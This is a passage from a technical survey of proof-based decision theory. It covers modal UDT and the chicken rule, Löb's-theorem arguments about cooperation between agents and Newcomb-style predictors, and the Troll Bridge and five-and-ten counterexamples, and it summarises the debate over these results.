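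Modal UDT does not need an axiom that lists all the outcomes, which would seem to give it the answers. Every modal formula without letters is settled by an axiom of the form "not □ⁿ⊥" if n is large enough, and the same axioms settle what an agent with the chicken rule does. Modal UDT therefore needs only more consistency axioms for any problem of this kind. It also does at least as well as a rival agent on a provably extensional problem if modal UDT's proof system can prove which action the rival takes and which outcome the rival gets.

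No choice of axiom is best for every problem. Modal UDT with the stronger system has its own evil problem, which a still stronger version can win, and so on without end. How much this counts against the agent depends on what it is compared with. The stronger version chooses in the same way as the weaker one, and wins the weaker one's evil problem because it can prove more. The weaker agent couldn't have gained by taking action 2 itself, since the prediction would then have been action 2. It loses only in comparison with a different agent put in its place, which is the comparison that the optimality result uses.

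Provable extensionality holds automatically if the universe only runs the agent and looks up the payoff for its action. It can fail if the payoff depends on what some system proves about the agent, because two agents may take the same action while only one of them provably does so. Modal UDT takes the worse action in a modified five-and-ten problem of this type.

Giving the agent more axioms as it searches doesn't remove the difficulty. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* discusses an "escalating" version that begins with PA and, each time a search fails, adds the axiom that the system it has just used is consistent. Later searches can then prove that the earlier ones failed, which ordinary modal UDT can't do. The post constructs a universe in which even a system with more of these axioms can't predict the agent's choice. In another universe, where such a system does predict the choice,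 an agent that always takes the same action does better than the escalating one.

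## When other parties must foresee the choice

The chicken rule keeps S from proving which action the agent will take. This does no harm in the choice between five and ten, because nobody else needs to foresee the action. In other games, the agent does well only if a second player or a predictor can work out its choice in advance. If that party also relies on proofs in S, the rule prevents it from doing so.

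### Copies, and an opponent that matches moves

Two copies of Slepnev's agent cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and so do two copies of Nisan's, because S can prove that both copies make the same move without proving which move it is. Nisan's first proof used Löb's theorem, but Slepnev pointed out that the proof didn't need it.

Löb's theorem is more useful when the second player is a different program. A reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* proposed an opponent B that cooperates if and only if the other player makes the same move. B can't see A's move before choosing its own, so it cooperates if S proves that A and B make the same move, and otherwise it defects.

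If B has no chicken rule of its own, it defects against A. Suppose S proved that the two moves are the same. S could check that proof, so it would prove that B cooperates, and therefore that A cooperates. But a sound S can't prove that an agent with the chicken rule cooperates, so it can't prove that the moves are the same, and B defects.

If B also has the chicken rule, as the reader wanted, B cooperates as long as both players check their actions in the same order. Whether the rule fires for an agent's first or second action depends only on S, and S can prove this. So S proves that if the rule fires for one player, it fires for the other with the same action. Now suppose the rule fires for neither player and S proves that their moves are the same. Then B cooperates. With the payoffs used earlier, A finds a value of 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, and no other values, because a second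 value for either action would have set off the rule. So A cooperates too.

So in every case, if S proves that the moves are the same, they are the same. By Löb's theorem, S proves that they are the same, and both players cooperate.

### Two agents that check in opposite orders

The checking order can matter, even though the rule never fires if S is sound. A LessWrong post from March 2013 describes a game in which it does, though its author had previously thought it obvious that the order wouldn't matter.

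Both players run Slepnev's agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma where a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Player A checks "defect" first and player B checks "cooperate" first. Each cooperates with an exact copy of itself.

In a model of S where "S is inconsistent" holds, S proves every sentence, so each player takes the first action its rule checks. A defects and gets 5, and B cooperates and gets 0. Anything S proves holds in every model of S, including this one, so S can't prove "if A defects, B defects", the conditional that would give A a reason to cooperate. The only utility S could prove for A's defecting is 5, and the only one for B's cooperating is 0.

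Suppose A found a value for each of its actions. Defecting would be worth 5, the highest payoff in the game, so A would defect. Since S is sound, A would actually get 5, so B would cooperate. But B has no reason to cooperate, because its rule doesn't fire and it can't find a value above 0 for cooperating, while defecting always pays more than 0. So A must lack a value for at least one action, and Slepnev's agent then stops without choosing. If the game pays out only after both players have moved, B stops as well. Otherwise B would defect because of a proven payoff that it would never receive.

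The two programs differ only in the order of two checks, neither of which ever finds a proof. Copies of the same program don't have this problem because they take the same action in the model that causes it.

One commenter asked whether an agent should cooperate with a version of itself that has some innocent-looking change, even without a proof that it won't be the one who gets 0. The commenter thought that UDT is basically a theory for a single player who looks for perfect copies of itself in the world, and that games between different players probably need some big new insight. Participants in an earlier exchange under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* had sorted such games by difficulty. With an oracle, games between identical players with identical payoffs are trivial and games between different programs are moderately difficult, but for games with different payoffs they had "no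 foothold at all".

### Attempts to repair the order problem

A reader of the 2013 post suggested going back to the agent that looks for proofs of "if A takes a, the utility is at least u", because it has no chicken step. That agent needed an arbitrary time limit, which the reader proposed replacing with a stronger oracle that reports the value an endless calculation eventually settles on. The agent could then survey all theorems of this form and take the action with the highest u. If there were no highest u, it would stop with an error.

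The post's author replied that this agent always stops with an error. Suppose S proves that it will. Then S proves that the agent takes no action, so "if A takes a, the utility is at least u" is provable for every u. There is no highest u, so the agent stops with an error. This reasoning can be formalized in S, so by Löb's theorem S proves that the agent stops with an error, and it does. The argument doesn't depend on the game, so the agent fails even at choosing between five and ten. The reader accepted this and saw no way to fix it without adding some equivalent of the chicken rule.

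The reader then asked about a different chicken step, in which the agent goes through all the theorems of S in some sequence and takes action a as soon as it reaches the theorem "A ≠ a". The reader wanted to know whether two players would still clash if they used different sequences. According to the reply, the players are safe if S can prove that the first such theorem in each sequence names the same action. If S can't prove this, there is again a model in which the players act differently.

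The author argued more generally that every consistent S of this kind has a model in which S proves everything. What an agent would do in that model limits what S can prove about the agent. Rewriting the chicken step changes what the agent does in the model but can't remove the model.

### A predictor that looks for a proof

In Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor runs the agent's program. Suppose instead that the predictor searches for a proof, putting $1,000,000 in the second box if PA proves that A takes only that box and leaving the box empty otherwise. Suppose also that A's proof system S is PA and that PA is sound.

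If PA is sound, it can't prove which action an agent with the rule takes. It therefore never proves "A = one", so the second box is empty and the agent can get at most 1,000 dollars. A program that outputs "one" without reasoning gets 1,000,000 dollars, because PA easily proves what it does.

Slepnev's agent doesn't even collect the 1,000. If A checks "two" first, the rule makes it take both boxes in a model where PA is inconsistent. PA proves everything in this model, including that A takes only one box, so the second box is full and A gets 1,001,000. If A checks "one" first, the same thing happens in a model where PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. There, the rule makes A take both boxes when it checks "two", while PA proves that the rule makes A take one box when it checks "one". So whichever action A checks first, 1,001,000 is the only utility that PA could prove for taking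 both boxes. If A found a value for each action, it would take both boxes to get that sum but receive only 1,000, and PA would have proved something false. A therefore never finds both values, and it stops without choosing.

Modal UDT, which searches for the best outcome first and has only an implicit chicken rule, also gets at most 1,000 dollars here. If PA proved that this agent takes one box, PA would also prove that taking both leads to 1,001,000 dollars, the best outcome. Taking one box can't lead to that sum, so the agent would take both boxes, contrary to what PA had proved.

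The loss depends on what the predictor does when it finds no proof. If PA is sound, it doesn't prove "A = two" either, so a predictor that filled the box unless PA proved two-boxing would fill it for the same agent.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the counterpart to the first predictor is a program called FairBot, which cooperates if S proves that its opponent cooperates. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, by Löb's theorem. FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates. It never cooperates with an agent that has the chicken rule, because S can't prove that the agent cooperates.

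### How much of this is the rule's fault

Some of these problems affect every agent that chooses by checking what PA proves. Suppose two universes offer the same two actions. The first rewards the agent if PA proves that it takes action 1, and the second rewards it if PA proves that it takes action 2. A program that always outputs the same action gets the reward in one of them. To get it in both, an agent would have to act differently in the two universes, and PA would have to prove that it does.

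Suppose the agent can tell the universes apart only by its oracle's answers. In a model where PA is inconsistent, the oracle answers yes to every question in both universes, so the agent does the same thing in both. PA therefore can't prove that the agent takes action 1 in the first and action 2 in the second. This argument doesn't use a chicken rule.

A commenter on *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* noted that the obstacle disappears if the universes use a stronger system than PA, built by adding an axiom that PA is consistent, then an axiom that the resulting system is consistent, and so on. An agent can then win in both universes by taking one action if its proof search succeeds and another if it fails. The commenter thought that n such problems, one for each of n actions, would need at least n − 1 added axioms.

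Whether a predictor can foresee the choice of an agent that has some form of the chicken rule depends on what each of them can prove. Two cases in *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* show this. In one, the predictor again searches all proofs in PA. The agent asks modal UDT's questions in the usual order, from 1,001,000 dollars down, but searches proofs in ZFC, which is stronger than PA, and only up to some length N.

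ZFC proves that PA is sound, so it proves that if PA proves "A = one", then A takes one box. The converse also holds, because A's run is finite and PA can trace it to the end. ZFC therefore has a short proof that the second box is full exactly when A takes only that box. If N is large enough, A finds a proof that taking one box yields 1,000,000. If ZFC is consistent, A finds no proof of the statements it checks earlier, such as that taking both boxes yields 1,001,000. A therefore takes one box, the predictor traces A's run, and the box is full.

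The agent's questions about the impossible prize still serve as the chicken rule, but they ensure only that no proof within a certain length reveals its choice, and this predictor can use proofs of any length.

A predictor can foresee an agent's choice even if the agent has an oracle, provided that the predictor has a stronger one. In *agent simulates predictor using second level oracles*, which credits the idea to Jessica Taylor, the agent is modal UDT with an oracle for ZFC. The predictor's oracle reports what follows from PA together with every true sentence of the form "all numbers pass this check", where the check is a finite calculation. "No number encodes a ZFC proof of S" has that form for any sentence S. The predictor can therefore prove that the agent's proof searches fail, which ZFC can't do, and it foresees the agent's choice. The agent takes one box and gets 1,000,000. So the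 rule hides an agent from a predictor limited to the agent's own proofs, but a predictor with other means may still foresee its choice.

### When the agent can simulate its predictor

Gary Drescher described Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which greater computing power seems to hurt the agent. The predictor is weak but can work out by general reasoning what the agent will do, while the agent is powerful enough to simulate the predictor step by step.

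The agent can therefore learn what is in the second box before it decides. If the box is full, taking both boxes yields 1,001,000 instead of 1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both yields 1,000 instead of nothing, so the agent takes both in either case. The predictor can follow this reasoning without simulating anything, so it leaves the second box empty and the agent gets 1,000.

The other case in *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* makes this precise by swapping the two searches. The predictor now searches ZFC proofs up to length N, and the agent searches all proofs in PA. PA can trace the predictor's finite run, so it proves what the prediction is. If the prediction were "one", PA would prove that taking both boxes yields 1,001,000, and the agent would take both. If the prediction is "two", PA proves that taking both yields 1,000, and the agent finds no proof of anything better.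 ZFC proves all of this in a short proof, which the predictor finds, so it predicts "two" and leaves the box empty. The version with oracles ends the same way.

A commenter on the first of these posts noted that the agent's system, PA, doesn't prove that the predictor's system is consistent, so one could argue that the agent is right to take both boxes. The commenter still found it worrying that PA proves "if A takes one, the utility is 0" rather than "if A takes one, the utility is 1,000,000". The chicken rule was meant to exclude values that S derives from "A ≠ one", but here PA derives the 0 from the predictor's output. The agent therefore has exactly one value for the action, as the rule guarantees, but anyone who thinks the prediction would have been different will consider that value wrong.

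People disagree about whether this counts against the agent. One can call the problem unfair, because the payoff depends on how the agent reaches its decision as well as on the decision. For example, a weak predictor can foresee that a program will take one box if the program decides after a little general reasoning, but may not be able to if the program first runs a huge simulation. A comment on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* listed Agent Simulates Predictor and the Prisoner's Dilemma between unlike players among the slightly unfair problems for which the theory had no good explanation.

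Someone else asked whether the agent could prove that relying on any proof longer than some length leaves it with only 1,000 dollars. Slepnev replied that it could, but that his formal agent had no way to act on this. It would have to find a proof and then ignore it, and its decision rule doesn't allow that.

### Turning the rule on the predictor

Nesov suggested in 2012 that the agent could apply the chicken rule to the predictor's decision instead of its own. He thought the difficulty was that the agent predicts the same output from the predictor whichever action it considers. The agent can compare actions meaningfully only if the prediction differs between them, which requires that the agent not already know what the prediction will be.

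In his patch, the predictor tries to prove that the agent takes one box, and predicts two-boxing if it finds no proof. So if the predictor's proof system is sound, a prediction of one-boxing is always correct. The patch also makes the agent search all proofs up to some bound M and take both boxes if one of them shows that the predictor predicts one-boxing.

Suppose the agent could prove within the bound that the prediction is "one". The predictor would have proved that the agent takes one box, but the agent would take both, so the predictor's system would have proved something false. So if both systems are sound, the agent can't prove within the bound that the prediction is "one". It may still be able to prove the conditional it needs, "if I take one box, the predictor predicts one". Nesov hoped that this would also make the agent simple enough for the weak predictor to foresee.

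Slepnev asked whether the predictor would simply predict two-boxing. Nesov answered that it is supposed to predict "one", and that the extra step only keeps the agent from inferring this unconditionally in its first M steps. As with the finite chicken rule, the aim is only to keep a fact unpredicted for a while.

Wei Dai didn't follow this answer, and wrote that Slepnev didn't either. Dai argued that if the predictor outputs "one", there is a proof of this that records the predictor's run, and its length is proportional to the running time. An agent that goes through all proofs up to a sufficient length will find it. The extra step can't prevent this unless it stops the predictor from outputting "one".

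Nesov replied that the agent decides before it gets that far, because it soon proves that the predictor will predict "one" if the agent takes one box. The bound M is very small compared with what the agent could compute. For example, the record of the predictor's run might take a million symbols, while the agent finds its conditionals within 500 symbols and the extra step covers 1,100. Deciding early may also allow the predictor to foresee the choice.

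This answers Wei Dai's objection if the short proof of the conditional exists. But the conditional states that a limited search by the predictor will succeed if the agent takes one box, and nobody in the discussion proved it. Nesov listed as an open problem the task of formalizing his analysis and proving that the agent takes one box and the predictor foresees it.

Wei Dai also asked how the agent would know which parts of the world are "opponents" whose decisions it should make unpredictable to itself. He thought this might be fatal to the approach and was surprised not to find it among the open problems. Nesov answered that he had only collected several uses of one trick and had not proposed a complete decision procedure. He suggested that perhaps an agent should make all sorts of facts impossible for it to predict outright, but predictable given an assumption about its own action, and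 that this might be what it means to gain control over an event. An agent would then have a reason to do this for as many events as possible and wouldn't need to single out opponents. He left open whether this can be done in general.

### Diagonalization as a defence against being predicted

Nesov called the chicken rule the "diagonal step", and the term has since spread to conflicts between people. Habryka, in *Diagonalization*, traces his use of the word to Nesov's 2012 post. He describes a person whose adversary can predict, with little effort, everything they will do, including how they will react to being predicted. The adversary can treat this person as part of the environment and choose whatever action produces the reaction it wants. Habryka calls this "diagonalizing" against the weaker party.

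To do this, the adversary has to gather information about the person, use it to predict what they will do, and find inputs that lead them to act as it wishes. Habryka matches these tasks with three defences: shutting out sources of information that the adversary could control, removing the adversary from one's surroundings, and behaving erratically. A commenter objected that erratic behaviour backfires against an adversary that predicts everything, because the erratic act will be the one it wanted. The commenter thought a person facing such an adversary does better to follow a fixed protocol and keep the range of possible actions small. Habryka agreed with the caveat.

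In the comments on *Diagonalization*, Nesov objected that this use of the word reverses the roles. In his sense, the one who diagonalizes is the target of a prediction and acts against it, so the prediction doesn't get made. Habryka accepted this as the narrow meaning but wanted a word for the broader phenomenon of simulating others to exploit them.

Nesov also rejected the picture of a larger agent that contains a smaller one. He wrote that two programs can reason about each other without an infinite regress, and that an agent can even diagonalize itself, as it does under the chicken rule. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the larger agent has to stay predictable and avoid "any sudden movements in its thoughts" so that the smaller predictor can foresee its choice and fill the box.

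## Problems in which the agent misjudges the action it does not take

If S is sound, the chicken rule ensures that S proves at most one utility for each action, but nothing ensures that this utility is correct. In Agent Simulates Predictor, PA proves that taking one box pays nothing, and one could attribute this to the predictor, which follows the agent's reasoning. An agent can also misjudge an action when it faces no predictor or other player, and lose as a result, even though the rule's guarantee holds.

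### Models in which the agent takes the other action

Benja Fallenstein traced the misjudgement to the rule itself. A theory proves a sentence exactly when the sentence holds in all of the theory's models, so "S proves A = a → U = u" means that U returns u in every model of S in which A takes a. Fallenstein calls these models "impossible possible worlds". In effect, the agent judges an action by all the worlds in which it takes that action.

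Suppose A takes ten in the ordinary five-and-ten problem. The models in which it takes five are then nonstandard. A has the same program in those models, and according to Fallenstein, it outputs five there because of the chicken rule. "S proves A ≠ five" holds in those models, although no real proof exists, so the rule applies. The rule therefore ensures that there is a model in which A takes five, but in general A takes five there only because it has "proved" that it won't.

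This does no harm in the ordinary problem, because U returns 5 for the action five whatever S proves about A, even in the odd models where the rule fires. It causes problems when U returns a different value in those models.

### A five-and-ten problem with a penalty

Fallenstein constructed such a universe. Call its two actions "safe" and "risky", and let S be PA. The safe action always pays 5. The risky action pays 10, unless PA proves that the agent doesn't take it, in which case it pays 0:

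- U = 10 ↔ A = risky and not □(A ≠ risky)
- U = 5 ↔ A = safe
- U = 0 ↔ A = risky and □(A ≠ risky)

The formula "not □(A ≠ risky)" means that A takes the risky action in at least one model of PA, so one can read it as "it was possible for A to take the risky action". On this reading, an agent that takes the risky action gets 10 if it was possible for it to do so, and 0 if it wasn't.

If PA is sound, no agent gets the 0, because PA never proves that an agent won't do what it does. A program that outputs "risky" without any reasoning gets 10. Modal UDT, which looks for an action that provably leads to the best outcome, then the next best, and so on, gets only 5.

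To see why, let W be the sentence "A = risky → □(A ≠ risky)". PA can tell from U's code that W is equivalent to "A = risky → U = 0". The proof of W goes as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves W. It then also proves "A = risky → U = 0".
2. Suppose A takes the risky action. PA proves "A = safe → U = 5", so modal UDT's search ends with the safe action unless it has already found a proof that the risky action pays 10 or 5. PA must therefore have proved one of these.
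3. U returns only one number. PA has now proved two different utilities for the risky action, so it also proves "A ≠ risky".
4. Steps 2 and 3 show that if A takes the risky action, PA proves that it doesn't. This is W, so W is true if PA proves it.
5. PA can carry out steps 1 to 4 itself, so by Löb's theorem it proves W.

If A took the risky action, W would imply that PA had proved the false statement "A ≠ risky". So if PA is sound, A takes the safe action. In every model where A takes the risky action, PA "proves" that it doesn't, and the utility is 0.

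The rule's guarantee still holds. If PA proved "A ≠ risky", it would also prove "A = risky → U = 10". This is the first sentence modal UDT checks, so A would take the risky action, and PA would be unsound. PA therefore proves exactly one utility for each action, 5 for the safe one and 0 for the risky one.

### Why this is worse than an "evil" problem

Modal UDT also does badly on its "evil" problem. Fallenstein finds that failure easier to accept, because the agent itself would not gain by choosing differently, and PA proves conditionals consistent with this.

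In other problems, the lack of a proof serves as a warning. Suppose one action brings a reward if PA is consistent, and the other brings it if PA is inconsistent. If modal UDT starts by looking for proofs about the first action, PA proves no outcome for that action. Fallenstein accepts a poor result in a problem of this sort because the missing conditional shows that PA doesn't settle what the action leads to.

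In the modified five-and-ten problem, PA proves exactly one outcome for each action, a condition Fallenstein calls "fully informative". Fallenstein had earlier proved that modal UDT chooses optimally whenever this condition holds, if we take each action to lead to the outcome that PA proves for it. Taking the 5 is optimal by that standard. Fallenstein objects that the standard itself relies on the odd models, so it can't reveal the mistake.

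A proof system stronger than PA might do better, depending on the order in which the agent checks its actions. This order also matters in a simpler problem by Sam Eisenstat.

### Eisenstat's counterexample

The agent in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* takes action 1 if PA proves that this pays 10, and otherwise takes action 2. Action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if not, while action 2 pays 5. PA proves that action 1 pays 0, so the agent takes action 2. Action 1 corresponds to the risky action in Fallenstein's problem, and action 2 to the safe one.

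Although the universe no longer refers to proofs about the agent, modal UDT makes the same mistake if it checks the risky action first. If PA proves "A ≠ risky", it also proves that the risky action yields 10. The agent's first check then succeeds, and the agent takes the risky action. PA can verify this, so it proves both "A = risky" and "A ≠ risky". For this agent, "PA proves A ≠ risky" is therefore equivalent to "PA is inconsistent", so the same proof by Löb's theorem works with one extra step.

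Eisenstat wrote the example to refute the conjecture that if P → Q has a much shorter proof than P → not-Q, then Q really would have followed from P. Scott Garrabrant wrote up the conjecture, and *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* describes it as an attempt, made at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop, to justify some statements about what would have happened. Readers of Slepnev's 2011 post had also hoped that proof length would separate spurious conditionals from intended ones.

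In Eisenstat's problem, PA proves "A = risky → U = 0" and does not prove that the risky action yields any other utility. The conjecture therefore implies that if the agent had taken the risky action, it would have got nothing and PA would have been inconsistent. Eisenstat thinks both conclusions are wrong. He adds that one might be unsure what to expect, but it is surprising for a theory to imply the less plausible answer with certainty. He also found a counterexample to a later revision of the conjecture.

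The example also works for an agent that can search only proofs up to some length n. PA still has a short proof that the risky action yields 0, and its length grows only with the logarithm of n. PA now also proves that the risky action yields 10, because tracing the agent's run shows that it takes the safe action. But any such proof must be longer than n, since the agent would otherwise have found it and taken the risky action. Nesov's finite chicken rule does not help, because its guarantee assumes that the intended conditionals have proofs short enough for the agent to find.

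### The troll under the bridge

Abram Demski retold the example as a story in *Troll Bridge*, which credits the results to Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. The agent can instead wade through the stream, which is worse than crossing safely but better than an explosion. The agent gets +10 for crossing if PA is consistent, −10 for crossing if PA is inconsistent, and 0 for not crossing.

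These payoffs are Eisenstat's on a different scale. Doubling his 10, 5 and 0 and subtracting 10 gives 10, 0 and −10. The agent is modal UDT, which considers crossing first. PA proves that crossing yields −10, and the agent does not cross the bridge.

A commenter found a gap in Demski's version of the proof. The proof first assumes that the agent crosses, then assumes that PA proves "crossing yields −10", and applies Löb's theorem while the first assumption is still in force. This is invalid in general, because "P → Q" doesn't follow from "P → (□Q → Q)". If it did, choosing "□Q → Q" as P would make "(□Q → Q) → Q" provable for every Q. With a contradiction as Q, PA would then prove its own inconsistency.

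Making the suppositions in the opposite order, as in the proof of W, closes the gap. Suppose first that PA proves "if the agent crosses, U = −10", and then that the agent crosses. Then PA is inconsistent and the bridge blows up. So if the agent crosses, U = −10. This is the sentence we supposed PA proves, and we derived it from that supposition alone, so Löb's theorem applies.

The same commenter, whom Demski calls Stuart, had first objected that the argument seems to depend on the agent's default action. If the agent crossed whenever it found no proof, its crossing would no longer imply that it had proved crossing worthwhile. Demski answered that the troll could then also punish the agent for crossing by default. He added that it would be worrying anyway if the agent's good sense depended on such a detail. Later in the exchange, he gave a simpler answer for this agent. PA proves that not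 crossing yields 0, so the search always ends before it reaches the default.

### Changing the order of the checks

The order in which the agent checks its actions matters. A reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* asked what Slepnev's agent would do if S proved both that it doesn't take action 1 and that it doesn't take action 2. Someone replied that the agent would take the action it checked first, and that the order "doesn't matter, because this can only happen if S is unsound". But the order determines what the agent does in models where S "proves" everything, as it did in the game between two agents with opposite orders. In Eisenstat's problem, this changes the real payoff.

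Suppose Slepnev's agent uses PA, and PA can prove that the oracle's answers are correct. First let the chicken rule check the risky action before the safe one, and let V be the sentence "A = risky → U = 0". If PA proves V, there are three cases:

- PA is inconsistent. The rule makes A take the risky action, which pays 0.
- PA is consistent but disproves the safe action. The rule makes A take the safe action, because a consistent PA never disproves the action that A checks first.
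- PA disproves neither action. It then proves only one utility for each, 0 for the risky one and 5 for the safe one, and A takes the safe one.

V is true in all three cases, so it is true if PA proves it. By Löb's theorem, PA proves V. The agent records 0 for the risky action and 5 for the safe one, and gets 5.

If the rule instead checks the safe action first, A takes the safe action whenever PA is inconsistent. A therefore takes the risky action only if PA is consistent, and in that case the action yields 10. PA can prove this directly from the code, without Löb's theorem. A records 10 for the risky action and 5 for the safe one, so it takes the risky one. Since PA is consistent, A gets 10.

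The models of PA show where the difference comes from:

| What holds in the model | Risky action checked first | Safe action checked first |
|---|---|---|
| PA is inconsistent | takes risky, gets 0 | takes safe, gets 5 |
| PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency | takes safe, gets 5 | takes risky, gets 10 |
| Neither of these, as with the ordinary numbers | takes safe, gets 5 | takes risky, gets 10 |

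An agent that checks the risky action first takes it only in models where PA is inconsistent, which are the models where that action yields 0. An agent that checks the safe action first takes the safe action in those models, so they don't count against the risky one.

Modal UDT behaves the same way. If it checks whether the safe action leads to 10 before it checks the risky one, it takes the risky action and gets 10. Such an agent crosses the bridge in Troll Bridge.

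This affects Eisenstat's first version of the counterexample, which he posted as a comment. That agent had an explicit chicken rule that checked the safe action first. He claimed that PA proves the risky action yields 0, but with that order of checks, PA proves that it yields 10. His argument relied on the agent taking the risky action exactly when PA proves that this action yields 10, which he had shown only for the case where PA is consistent. If PA is inconsistent, the rule makes the agent take the safe action. The agent in his later write-up has no separate chicken step, and the argument there is correct.

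### A troll that punishes the rule

The agent that checks the safe action first escapes because this troll tests only whether PA is consistent. Demski intends the troll to punish agents that cross for a dumb reason, and one can adapt it to this agent by having it blow up the bridge if the agent crosses because the chicken rule fired. For Slepnev's agent, this version of the problem is Fallenstein's universe, in which the risky action yields 0 if PA proves that the agent doesn't take it.

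The order then makes no difference. Suppose again that PA proves V. If the rule fires for the risky action, that action yields 0. If the rule fires for the safe action, A doesn't take the risky one. If the rule doesn't fire, A finds 0 for the risky action and 5 for the safe one, so it takes the safe one. V is true in each case, whichever action A checks first, so by Löb's theorem PA proves it. A gets 5 with either order, and it passes up the 10 because of a penalty it could never incur if PA is sound.

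The order matters again if the agent uses a stronger proof system while the universe still depends on what PA proves. Let T be PA with the extra axiom "PA is consistent", and let the agent search for proofs in T.

An agent that checks the risky action first now gets 10. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take the risky action, T would prove it too, and the chicken rule would make the agent take it. PA could verify this, so PA would be inconsistent. T has the axiom that PA is consistent, so it proves that PA has no such proof, and hence that the risky action yields 10.

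The stronger system does not help an agent that checks the safe action first. PA can prove that if PA is inconsistent, so is T, and the agent takes the safe action. If T disproves the risky action, then PA proves "if PA is consistent, A ≠ risky". Since PA also proves "if PA is inconsistent, A ≠ risky", it disproves the risky action outright. So whenever the rule fires for the risky action, the agent gets 0, and the argument with V works as before. The same holds with further axioms of this kind.

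These results hold for both Slepnev's agent and modal UDT:

| Agent's proof system and first action checked | Payoff in Eisenstat's problem | Payoff in Fallenstein's problem |
|---|---|---|
| PA, risky | 5 | 5 |
| PA, safe | 10 | 5 |
| PA + "PA is consistent", risky | 10 | 10 |
| PA + "PA is consistent", safe | 10 | 5 |

In Eisenstat's problem, the payoff depends only on the action and on a fixed fact about PA. The optimality theorem for modal UDT therefore applies, and "PA is consistent" is the true axiom whose existence it guarantees. In Fallenstein's problem, the payoff also depends on what PA proves about the agent, so the theorem does not apply. If one adapts either universe to refer to the agent's own stronger system, the agent that checks the risky action first gets 5 again.

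### Is the agent's conclusion absurd?

Demski thinks the agent's decision to stay off the bridge makes sense, because a proof-based agent can't prove its own logic consistent and the bridge's safety depends on that consistency. But he finds the agent's reasoning crazy. The agent ought to be uncertain about what would happen if it crossed, and instead it is certain of an explosion. It also reasons as if crossing could make PA inconsistent.

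Eisenstat had considered the defence that such judgements depend on what the reasoner knows. We know that PA is consistent, but an agent that reasons in PA does not. That ignorance would explain why PA proved nothing about the risky action, but PA does prove a claim about it, and the claim seems wrong.

In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, Eisenstat blames the proof's step from "the agent takes the risky action" to "its proof search succeeded". He calls this step causally backwards, because the search causes the action. In causal models drawn as networks of variables, cutting a variable's links to its causes before changing its value prevents such inferences, because the change then affects only the variables downstream of it. He writes that logic doesn't yet have a good counterpart to this operation.

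Demski makes a similar point with the "smoking lesion", a standard example in which a lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. Evidential decision theory judges an action by what the agent would expect after learning that it had taken that action, so it seems to advise against smoking. In Troll Bridge, inconsistency plays the role of the lesion. The agent adds "I cross" to what it knows, as if it had observed itself crossing, and works out what must have led to it.

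Some readers saw nothing wrong with this. In one reader's account, the agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It would then have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do, so the bridge would blow up. Demski agreed that this wasn't obviously pathological, but he didn't think it was obviously sane either.

Demski compared it to a chess player who can force checkmate in four moves by putting the queen in danger. The player reasons that only poor players endanger their queen, that a poor player would bungle the next moves, and that the sacrifice will therefore fail. Demski thinks the player should judge a move by its consequences before drawing conclusions about the sort of player who would make it. In the discussion that followed, he conceded that a move that looks foolish can be fair evidence of more foolish moves to come.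 The reasoning is circular only if the move looks foolish solely because the player expects those later mistakes.

Another commenter thought the agent was reasoning as an outside observer should. An observer who knows the agent's code and sees it start to cross should conclude that its logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion, but the agent itself should consider only the effects of crossing. Demski agreed.

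Someone objected that a ban on reasoning backwards from actions would exclude sensible arguments too. Suppose a bridge is safe exactly when PA proves that it is safe. An agent might reason that if it crosses, it must have proved the bridge safe, and so the bridge is safe. The reply was that the agent doesn't need this argument. PA proves "if PA proves that the bridge is safe, then the bridge is safe", so by Löb's theorem PA proves that the bridge is safe, without any mention of crossing.

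The effect of the checking order weakens the defence that the agent is only taking its own proofs seriously. An agent that checks the safe action first takes its proofs just as seriously, yet crosses Demski's bridge and gets the 10. The two agents have different programs, so a defender can say that each has proved something true about itself. But "if the agent crosses, U = −10" is true of the original agent only because it never crosses, and its program differs from the other's only in what it would do if PA proved something false.

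Demski says his verdict on the proof-based agent depends almost entirely on whether it is unreasonable for the agent to think it controls PA's consistency. He has met defenders of proof-based decision theory who find the idea perfectly sensible. This question matters less with the troll that punishes the rule, because the agent need not connect crossing with PA's consistency at all. Demski's other complaint, that the agent uses a circular argument to reject an action as a sign of its own insanity, still applies.

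Demski could also imagine deciding that the proof-based agent's reasoning is sane after all. The agent can't know that crossing is safe and never knowingly takes a risk, so it would cross only if something had gone wrong. This defense doesn't apply to an agent that can cross as a calculated risk. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he otherwise defends evidential decision theory but calls Troll Bridge "real and concerning" for agents of that kind.

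## The rule for agents that reason with probabilities

An agent that can't prove what an action leads to can still compare actions by expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. It needs to know how probable each utility is if it takes action a. The standard way to calculate this is by conditioning:

P(U = u | A = a) = P(U = u and A = a) / P(A = a)

If the agent is certain that it won't take ten, both numbers on the right are 0 for that action, and 0/0 is undefined. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this is hard to avoid in ordinary probability theory, which gives every logical truth probability 1, so an agent that knows its own source code would be certain of its action before choosing it.

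This agent has no value for the action it didn't take, whereas the proof-based agent had too many. One can compare the two problems by treating the probability of a sentence as the total weight of the models in which it holds. The chicken rule ensures that every action is taken in some model of S, but the models in which A takes ten could still have a total weight of zero. An agent that divides by P(A = a) therefore needs a rule about probabilities.

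An agent's doubt about its hardware would also keep the probability of an action above zero, but it can make the agent expect the wrong consequences. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that will take the best action only if cosmic rays hit it. When it supposes that it takes this action, it expects to be damaged and would pay a large sum to have itself reset, so it may judge the best action to be worse than the alternative.

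### Taking any action that has probability zero

The most direct translation of the chicken rule is "take any action that has probability 0". If "A = ten" had probability 0, the agent would take ten. An agent that knew its own code and its exact probabilities could work this out and would give ten probability 1 instead, so no action could have probability 0.

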